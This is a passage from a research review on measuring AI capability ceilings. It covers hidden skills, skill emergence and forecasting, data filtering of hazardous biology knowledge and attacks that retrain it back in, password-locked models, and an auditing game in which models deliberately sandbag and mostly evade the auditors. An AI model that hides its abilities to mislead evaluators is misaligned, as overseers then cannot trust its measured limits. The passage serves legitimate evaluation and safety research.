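Park and colleagues think that after the turn the model is mainly learning to connect its prompts to concepts it has already separated. To test this, they replaced the part of the network that reads the prompt in earlier checkpoints with the same part from the final checkpoint. In some runs, the earlier checkpoints could then draw small blue circles from an ordinary prompt, from about the time the other methods began to work. In other runs the replacement did not help, so the explanation may not cover every case.

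Poor labels can widen the gap between having a skill and showing it. In a variant with circles and triangles, Park and colleagues hid the colour label on half of the red triangles and then asked for blue triangles, which the model had never seen. The model drew them with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps when given exaggerated prompts, but with ordinary prompts three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps.

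### Faces, and the limits of toy data

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. In one version, the combination left out of training was a woman wearing a hat. After two million training steps, the model did not produce such pictures from ordinary prompts. Changing its internal values did produce them, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. For about the last three-quarters of training, a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the model could not make these pictures, and a tester with access to its internals could have disproved that.

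A second version, with smiling women as the untrained combination, gives less clear support. According to the main text, the model eventually learned to generate them, but according to the appendix, it had not fully done so after two million steps. In both accounts, the model first drifted towards a combination it had seen and then changed direction.

The circles are an unusually easy case for a tester because there are only two properties with two values each, the missing combination is obvious, and the tester knows which internal direction stands for "blue". For a skill such as finding flaws in software, a tester has no short list of directions to try. Park and colleagues also did only five runs and no tests of statistical significance. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden skills suddenly, but acknowledge that further work must show how far the findings apply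 to real data. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can go from lacking a skill to having it in hidden form while its score on ordinary prompts barely changes.

### Reinforcement learning as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden skills in a language model by briefly training its checkpoints further. The main model studied was OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and a public series of checkpoints. Its developers first trained it on 3,896 billion tokens, or fragments of text, mostly from the web. In a second phase, called mid-training, they added up to 50 billion tokens of selected material, including school-style arithmetic problems.

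The probe uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. The model writes four answers to each problem. In one condition, a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0; in the other, a coin flip decides each reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all four answers receive the same reward. Each run went through 500 arithmetic word problems generated from templates and trained only a small set of added weights. Mao and colleagues then tested the model on 200 other problems from the same generator.

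The table gives the results for three checkpoints. The average gains, in percentage points, come from four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

| Training before the probe | Score before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | Dormant |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | Receptive |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | Autodidactic |

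Mao and colleagues call a checkpoint dormant when neither correct nor random rewards help much, receptive when only correct rewards do, and autodidactic, or self-taught, when random rewards can also help. Scores from ordinary prompts do not reliably distinguish the first two stages. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before the probe. Runs with correct rewards ended between 3.5% and 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint, and between 16.5% and 55% from the later one.

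Reachability, the quantity underlying the probe, is close to the budget-relative capability C(B), except that further training is the only method allowed and each procedure's score is averaged over the random variation between runs. A user who trains several times and keeps the best result could score well above that average.

With four runs per checkpoint, even the best result is unreliable. For the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens, three runs ended between 57% and 72.5% and the fourth at 1.5%. For the checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens, no run passed 19.5%. A tester who tried only the later checkpoint might have set the ceiling below what the earlier one had already reached. Mao and colleagues caution that the highest score among a limited number of runs does not estimate a capability ceiling.

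The stages also differ from task to task. One task required the model to look up and combine facts in the prompt about invented people and cities. With correct rewards, the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens went from 3% to about 97% on this task, although it was still dormant on arithmetic. On programming, a checkpoint 13 billion tokens into mid-training solved none of 200 problems before the probe and between 18.5% and 22% of them afterwards, so the earlier failures showed only what the model could do when asked in the original way.

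Two other models, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with seven billion, became receptive before they showed any sign of the third stage. SmolLM2 did not reach the third stage at any of the four checkpoints in the study.

### Elicited or taught?

The 79.5-point gain could mean that the rewards brought out a skill the checkpoint already had or taught it a new one. Correct rewards give the model information about which of its answers are right. Since the training and test problems can share templates, the model could use that information to learn a routine for each template and raise its score. Random rewards added only 4.3 points at the same checkpoint, so this procedure brought out very little without information about correctness.

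Yet the rewards supplied little information. Each run produced 2,000 answers, each marked only right or wrong. If the sampled answers were initially correct as often as the test answers, at 2.5%, only about one in ten groups of four contained a correct answer to reinforce at the start. Such sparse feedback makes it hard to teach arithmetic from nothing, and the same procedure achieved almost nothing with the checkpoint at 34 billion tokens. Training between that checkpoint and the later one must have supplied most of the skill that the rewards reinforced.

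The ingredients may have been present despite the early failure. Reinforcement learning of this kind can strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes produces, and at a success rate of 0.5%, about one group in fifty contains a correct answer. A dormant checkpoint might therefore respond to worked solutions, which show it correct answers directly. The low success rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because the checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens had the same starting score but responded differently. However, Mao and colleagues note that they matched the checkpoints only on their most likely answers, not on the full range of answers they might give.

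Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right. Suppose someone runs the training twice with the same random draws but a different answer key. Nothing in the training uses the key, so both runs produce the same answers, the same rewards and the same final model. A tester who picks the best of eight runs does use the key, but that choice conveys at most three bits of information, because log₂ 8 = 3.

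The gains from random rewards must then come from the model and its inputs. Mao and colleagues trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the best of 16 runs raised that checkpoint to 9.5% and the later one to 80%. In another experiment, they replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

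These successes were rare and often did not last. Across the mid-training checkpoints, 35 of 96 runs with random rewards scored at least 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 did at the end. All 15 fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero, under a stricter marking rule that required the answer on a separate line in the requested format. Most of these answers had the right number in the wrong layout.

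Scoring can also make a checkpoint look weaker than it is. Some models answered a problem and then went on to write another, and the scoring program sometimes took a number from the second one. For the OLMo-3 checkpoint at the end of pre-training, counting only the first block of text raised the score from 15.5% to 53% without any further training. If the same thing happened with OLMo-2, part of its gain may have come from learning to stop after the first answer.

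Mao and colleagues do not claim that the starting checkpoint already contained a complete method for solving the problems. Most likely, pre-training had given the model parts of the skill, and the correct rewards taught it to combine them and present the result. Either way, anyone with the weights and a modest training budget could have raised the checkpoint's score from 2.5% to about 82%, so the original score was not a limit on what they could get from it.

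### An order that holds on average

The programming results show that predicting a model's abilities from its previous checkpoint can fail after very little further training. At the end of pre-training, one run with correct rewards left OLMo-2's programming score at zero. After five billion more tokens of training, about 0.1% of the total so far, four such runs ended between 16.5% and 23%. The type of training data had also changed, so a developer who re-tests at fixed intervals of computing or data could miss the reason for the jump.

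If models always learned skills in the same order, a checkpoint's position in that order would show which skills it still lacked. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such an order in ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. They tracked accuracy on 91 tasks over up to the first trillion tokens of training. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combined simple steps, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

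Skills emerged in a similar order across models. Copying came early, followed by changes of letter case, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64. The model families were trained on different data, so the similarity is not just a product of one data set.

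A correlation of 0.81 still allows many exceptions. For 91 tasks without ties, the standard formula implies a typical difference of about 16 places between a task's positions in two models. The similarity also depends on the definition of emergence. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as present once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

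In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task passed the threshold after its component skills. In 19, it passed before one of them, and in three it passed before both. This order is weaker than the one Piaget claimed for his stages. A tester who finds that a checkpoint fails a component therefore cannot safely conclude that it will fail the combined task.

All these dates come from ordinary prompts with worked examples, so they mark when prompts began to work. In the image model, that could be thousands of steps after the skill had formed. Skills might form in a different order before prompts can elicit them.

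Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it at each checkpoint. They took the internal values a model produces while doing the task, found other tasks with similar values, and estimated the missing curve from their learning curves. On average, the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in a task's accuracy over training, depending on the model. But the method uses only internal values from prompts the model answered correctly, and it needs the other tasks' scores at every point on the curve. It can therefore reconstruct only past curves for tasks the model can already do, and can't be used to predict a skill that no checkpoint yet has.

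### The same skill at different times

Liu and colleagues compared one training run of each model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in their random starting values. One test gave the model the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether its most likely next token was 9.

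Models of the same size began to pass at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models had not learned the task by the end of training, while all ten models passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Three other tasks, including one that required identifying which person a sentence referred to, showed the same general pattern. The main results come from a single example per task, though Baherwani and colleagues report that larger sets of examples support them.

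Skills can form in a fairly stable order even if their timing is random. Copying may come before translation in nearly every run, even if the step at which each forms varies by thousands. But two skills that usually form close together could easily swap places. Nobody has yet repeated the 91-task comparison across many runs of one model, which would show how often that happens. Until then, a result from one training run is weak evidence that another run of the same design lacks a skill.

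Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden improvements to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. When a skill appeared, several attention heads, the units that do this, had just changed from spreading attention widely to focusing on the relevant tokens. The researchers copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before the improvement, and that checkpoint recovered most of the later performance.

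The copied patterns came from a model that already had the skill, so the result shows only that most of the other necessary parts were in place at the earlier checkpoint. A tester with only that checkpoint would have had no later patterns to copy. The exaggerated colour prompt used nothing from a more capable model, so it is better evidence that the skill was already there.

### Forecasts from internal signals

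If a skill depends on an internal part that forms first, detecting that part might give early warning of the skill. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Earlier research had identified a precursor, an attention head that attends to the preceding token. Howe trained 30 very small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. All had the same design and learned the same artificial language, but started from different random values.

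The skill appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, depending on the run. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed it in nearly the same order as they acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss, the model's average prediction error, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe then fixed a forecast window 300 steps wide and applied it to new runs. The skill appeared within the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

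In an adverse test, Howe designed a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful in its own right, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The precursor appeared in all ten, so the simple rule gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the skill in the model's output, gave none. With only ten runs, however, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

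A ceiling depends more on the opposite error, where a skill appears without warning. That never happened in Howe's first 30 runs, so the rate of such misses is below about 10% at the same confidence. If this held for a dangerous skill, a developer who saw no precursor could expect a period of safety before the next test. The length of that period would depend on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, the time between precursor and skill more than doubled.

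None of the four 2026 papers names a journal or conference that accepted it, so they had probably not passed peer review when they appeared. Howe's paper has a single author and lists no institution, but it reports that Howe registered the forecasts publicly before collecting the data, and it includes the forecasts that failed. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose internal precursors researchers already know. To rule out a dangerous skill this way, a developer would have to identify its precursor and then show that the model could not acquire the skill by another route.

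## Models trained on a restricted curriculum or filtered data

A developer can try to prevent a system from forming a skill by controlling what it learns from, rather than watching for signs that the skill is about to form. The idea of giving a machine a planned education goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing suggested building a program that resembled a child's mind and teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He expected the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the program.

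### Lessons for ages up to ten

*CurLL* (Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a curriculum for small language models. It sorts more than 1,300 skills from two real curricula into five stages. Stage 0 covers children up to age five, and each later stage covers about a year of school. A graph links each skill to those it builds on. For example, counting to 20 is a prerequisite for adding three-digit numbers.

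A larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the lessons, which consist of short texts, questions and answers. For each item, it received a skill and a word suited to the stage. The researchers chose the words using published ratings of the age at which people learn them. Each word was only a starting point for the text, so the limit on vocabulary was loose. The lessons for each stage totaled between 2.12 billion tokens (stage 0) and 6.78 billion (stage 4).

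Kalyan and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on different combinations of stages and tested each model on all five. A language model graded answers in three formats, each from 1 to 5, so total scores range from 3 to 15. A model trained only on stage 0 scored 12.62 on that stage and 6.73 on stage 4. A model trained on stages 0 to 3 in order scored 9.55 on stage 4, almost as high as the 9.82 scored by a model trained only on stage 4. Stages 0 to 3 together contain about two and a half times as much text as stage 4, which may explain part of the result. Still, the model could do some stage 4 work without having trained on any stage 4 text.

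When the researchers shuffled stages 0 to 3 together instead of teaching them in order, the model scored 9.07 on stage 4. A list of the training data is therefore not enough to determine how a model will do on untaught material.

These totals can't show which skills carried over. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer, the tasks are similar from stage to stage, and Gemma may have included later material in early lessons. A low score is also ambiguous. After training on all five stages in order, a model scored 11.56 on stage 0, down from 12.62 after training on stage 0 alone. It had evidently forgotten some of those lessons, but a tester who saw only the final model might conclude that it had never been taught them.

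### Removing one subject from the web

Data filtering removes one subject from a general collection of text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough public test of this, removed text related to dangerous biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, and later published the work at ICLR 2026.

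The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. To build the filter, they had a language model extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.

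The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the second phase. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the second phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which rejected about half of them, or 4.96% of all documents in that phase. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

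The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. It has a serious flaw: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options. They also made a second version that doesn't list the options and instead checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

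| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not listed | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they could not see the options, and their general scores hardly fell. On multiple choice, the models still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. On the original, flawed test, the model with the strong filter still scored about 40%. A developer with only that test might have thought the filter had left much of the knowledge in place.

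The models were weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test. They also did not test whether any model could help with a practical task. Their results support a ceiling on certain factual knowledge in a model of this size, which is a narrower claim than a ceiling on dangerous ability.

### Attempts to put the knowledge back

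O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models on the missing subject. They used 24,453 papers, including some that were sources for the test questions, and made two passes through them, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the subject throughout. In earlier research, by contrast, safeguards that developers add to a finished model had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

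The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers estimate that the original training took about 15,600 processor-hours, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as much. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training material. Producing WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

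Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles helps to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models this way, the filtered models' biology scores did not change, but the training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. If training on unrelated articles can restore an ability, the model must still have had most of it.

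The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, then asked their own models the questions with and without the relevant summary. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the summary in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and summaries in the prompt. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the result shows that the models could read and apply a given fact, but not that they could plan or carry out anything with it.

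### Filtering at Anthropic, and larger effects in 2026

Anthropic obtained a smaller effect with the same kind of filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier judged to contain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the general tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, or one third. The unfiltered model was already close to chance, which left little room to measure an effect, and the filtered model still scored above it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost points.

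Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show them. In models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models.

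*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed subjects, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. These results support the central claim of *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering can weaken one area of knowledge without much damage elsewhere. But both 2026 studies rely heavily on how well a model predicts text, and their largest models are far smaller than those that companies release.

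### How a missing ability can return

A capability ceiling that depends on withholding data can fail if the filter misses some of that data, or if the model infers the withheld information from related knowledge, receives it at run time or learns it in later training. A developer needs separate evidence against each of these failures, because even a perfect filter does not stop a user from pasting a relevant paper into the prompt.

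Leakage is hard to rule out at the scale of the web. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of labelled test documents on the target subject. If 1% of the 410 million web documents concerned that subject, the missed 2% would be about 82,000 documents, although these would contain fewer than two listed terms and so probably have less technical detail. Even small amounts of leaked data can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could produce some basic French because a few of its English training documents quoted French phrases. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish, but the model's predictions of Spanish text improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

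A classifier's test score doesn't reliably predict how much harmful text it will miss. The classifier that scored best on Chen and colleagues' artificial documents made results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real ones. A developer can compensate by removing everything doubtful, but the model then loses some general ability. People outside the company can rarely check any of this. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, complains that companies disclose very little about this stage of training.

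Even a perfect filter leaves related knowledge, from which a model may work out what is missing. Roland and colleagues removed all children's stories on certain topics from a set of two million. On stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, the filtered model predicted text as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. The stories share much of their vocabulary and plot, which makes a missing topic easier to predict, and predicting a story is not the same as deducing a laboratory method. The stage 4 scores of models taught only stages 0 to 3 suggest a similar carry-over. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. None of these experiments tested whether a large reasoning model could reconstruct removed science from what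 remained, so the size of this risk is unknown.

When a filtered model is given missing information at run time, its ability to use that information depends on reading and reasoning skills, which filters deliberately leave intact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model has to look something up, its user could have looked it up too, so the model may add little. That argument works for a single fact on a single page, but it is less convincing for a task that requires combining many sources, where a capable model might save a novice months of work. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien warns that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

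Enough further training can restore almost any missing capability, since someone with the weights could in principle repeat the training the developer left out. For this route, the useful result is an estimate of how much training that would take.

### The cost of relearning

The relearning cost L(s) is the least further training that brings a model's score up to s. If a budget B allows less further training than L(s), training alone cannot raise C(B) to s. A failed test shows that the model is below s now, but not whether reaching s would take an hour of further training or a month.

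Rathi and Radford's results show how badly a test can rank models. They compared their filtered models with one that had undergone unlearning, a procedure that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Before any retraining, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered ones, so it seemed the least capable in medicine. But its low score came from damage that was easy to repair, and it caught up with the unfiltered model fastest. At the largest size, retraining took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after token removal.

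The figure for document filtering also qualifies the case for filters like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted retraining more than ten times as long as safeguards added afterwards. Shilov and colleagues obtained a result in between when they removed biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 13 million tokens after unlearning, 85 million after filtering out biology articles, and 92 million after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The studies used different subjects, model sizes, filters and unlearning methods, so their ratios need not agree. All the ratios favor filtering, but a developer cannot assume a tenfold advantage without measuring it.

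The number of tokens needed to restore an ability depends on how the model is trained. If one training method restores it with 92 million tokens, L(s) is at most 92 million, and a better method or better-chosen documents might need far fewer. Likewise, the result from 305 million tokens of training in *Deep Ignorance* applies only to those particular runs, not to every run of that size. O'Brien and colleagues write that different attacks could probably extract more. A token count is still more useful than a failed test, because a developer can compare it with an attacker's resources.

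How strong a result looks also depends on the retraining budget. Roland and colleagues allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining on each removed subject, to represent an attacker with few resources. They expect that an attacker with much more could partly restore the removed capability, even in filtered models. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, set the level s at full parity with an unfiltered model, but it could be set lower, since a model might give dangerous help well before it reaches parity.

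As models grow, relearning filtered material may also take a smaller share of the computing power used for the original training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models fell further behind on medical text when it was missing from their training, but they needed proportionally less retraining to catch up. The share measured on a small model is therefore poor evidence about a large one with the same filter, and a developer would have to measure it again at the size it plans to release.

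## Fine-tuning as a test of whether a skill is missing

The amount of training a model needs to pass a test it first failed also helps to show whether it lacked the skill or merely did not show it. If training on a few good examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the skill already. If capable people train the model extensively and the score stays low, it more likely lacks the skill.

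The strength of the evidence from fine-tuning depends on s, the chance that training raises the score when the skill is present but hidden, and f, the chance that it raises the score when the skill is absent. Successful training multiplies the odds that the skill was present by s/f, and failed training multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). Suppose a tester starts with even odds and f is 10%. If s is 90%, failed training lowers the probability of a hidden skill from 50% to 10%. If s is 50%, it lowers the probability only to 36%.

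Longer fine-tuning makes success more likely whether or not the model already had the skill. Success after long training is therefore weaker evidence that the skill was there before, and failure is stronger evidence that it was not. Failures matter more for verifying a ceiling, because any skill the model can reach within the budget counts toward the ceiling, even if fine-tuning taught it.

To estimate s, researchers need models already known to have a skill that ordinary prompts do not bring out. They know of few natural cases, so they build artificial ones.

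### Skills hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to hide skills. The training examples showed a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it did not. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and most of the other prompts contained a decoy, such as a remark about swordfish.

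The resulting model looked weak without the password. The researchers could measure its hidden skill by supplying the password, then train the model without the password and see how much of that performance came back. They used separate problems to lock the model, recover the skill and run the final test.

| Task | Problems | Source of good examples | Score after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
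| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the score with the password |

In the three tasks with long written answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

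The shortfall on code errors probably came from the examples. The strong model had learned this task by reinforcement learning and did it better than a model trained on the reference explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as examples, the score came close to the one reached with the password.

Poor examples limit how much hidden skill fine-tuning can recover. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. A tester using such examples might see the score level off because of their quality and wrongly conclude that the model can do no better.

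Examples from one field often unlocked skills in others. Training on one category of maths problems restored performance in the other categories, and restoring one skill sometimes restored others even when each had its own password. If real models behaved the same way, testers could look for a dangerous skill by training on harmless problems. However, a later experiment produced a model on which this method failed.

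### Rewards in place of examples

Testers who have no good examples may still recognise a correct answer and reward it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of this. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers selected the 64 best answers and trained the model on them. They repeated this 50 times, checking 32,000 answers in total.

Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. They did worse on maths problems, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at them. If a model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no correct answers, in which case the method trains on 64 wrong ones. Rewards could not recover the skill when a model was locked to produce random tokens.

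*Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a study of small models that write secure scripts, reports the same dependence on early successes. This dependence may also have held back the dormant OLMo-2 checkpoints. A few mediocre examples can help. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps when they trained briefly on such examples before adding rewards.

So s is high for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, as long as the answers are good. It is lower for reinforcement learning, where it depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If a tester has only rewards and sees no improvement, they have learned little unless some of the model's attempts were correct.

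Both estimates may be too high for real models. The researchers had deliberately trained the strong behaviour into each model, so it was probably easier to recover than a skill learned incidentally. The weak model had also learned by imitating the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some good answers to build on. In a toy task, very small models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

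*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) took up the same approach, comparing worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and training a model not to refuse requests. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026), the methods that involved fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

### An auditing game with five models

These experiments did not show whether testers could tell a model with a hidden skill from an honest one, which requires knowing f as well as s. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to test this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

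The red team made two sandbagging models by training Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One, called Cedar, underperformed on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation.

The other three models were honest, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

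In an easier trial game, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. It did worse in the first phase of the main game, when it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three honest models, and it named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only model fit for deployment.

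In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 good examples of a test. It judged two of the five models correctly: it now identified Cedar as a sandbagger and no longer considered Maple a likely one. It still suspected Baobab and Yew, so false alarms fell from all three honest models to two. Its estimate that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, although Oak was a sandbagger.

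The stated probabilities probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded estimates of at least 90% for sandbagging models. The table shows how the main methods performed, including tests the researchers ran after the game.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicion, from failed tool calls | Frequent false alarms |
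| Changing the prompt | Smaller rise than for two honest models | 8-point rise on hacking puzzles | Similar or larger rises |
| Deception probes | Raised on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one example of the same task | Full recovery | Full recovery, tested after the game | Some rises of about 10 points, more at tic-tac-toe |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Large rises | Almost none | 10-point rise for the reference model |
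| Training against refusals | No rise | No rise | No rise |

A deception probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model is being dishonest. The probes gave higher readings for Cedar in many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

Training on one example of the same task was the only method that brought out the full hidden performance of both models. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this with Oak on the hacking puzzles. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its hacking score, which made Oak look honest. When harmless examples from another field do not unlock a skill, as happened here, a tester looking for a dangerous ability would have to train on that ability.

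Training against refusals did not work here, although it had worked on locked models in earlier research, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests.

### Elicitation is easier than detection

A rise in the score does not prove sandbagging, because an honest model's score can rise too. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although nobody had hidden a skill in it. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can play the game well. Piaget's critics had to guard against the same kind of error, and testing the models against a different opponent would control for it here.

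Oak's result also overstated the amount of sandbagging. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. The blue team also picked the stage of training with the best test score, which tends to inflate the result a little.

Testers measuring a capability ceiling do not need to know which models were sandbagging, because the higher score counts for honest models too. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task to remove any sandbagging while research on detection continues.

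Yew and Cedar also show the risk of inferring a model's ability from its general profile. The blue team expected Yew to be stronger than the small reference model and thought its real weakness was faked. Cedar's errors looked like those of a weaker model because it had learned to copy one. If such a copy is exact, it provably cannot be detected from behaviour alone.

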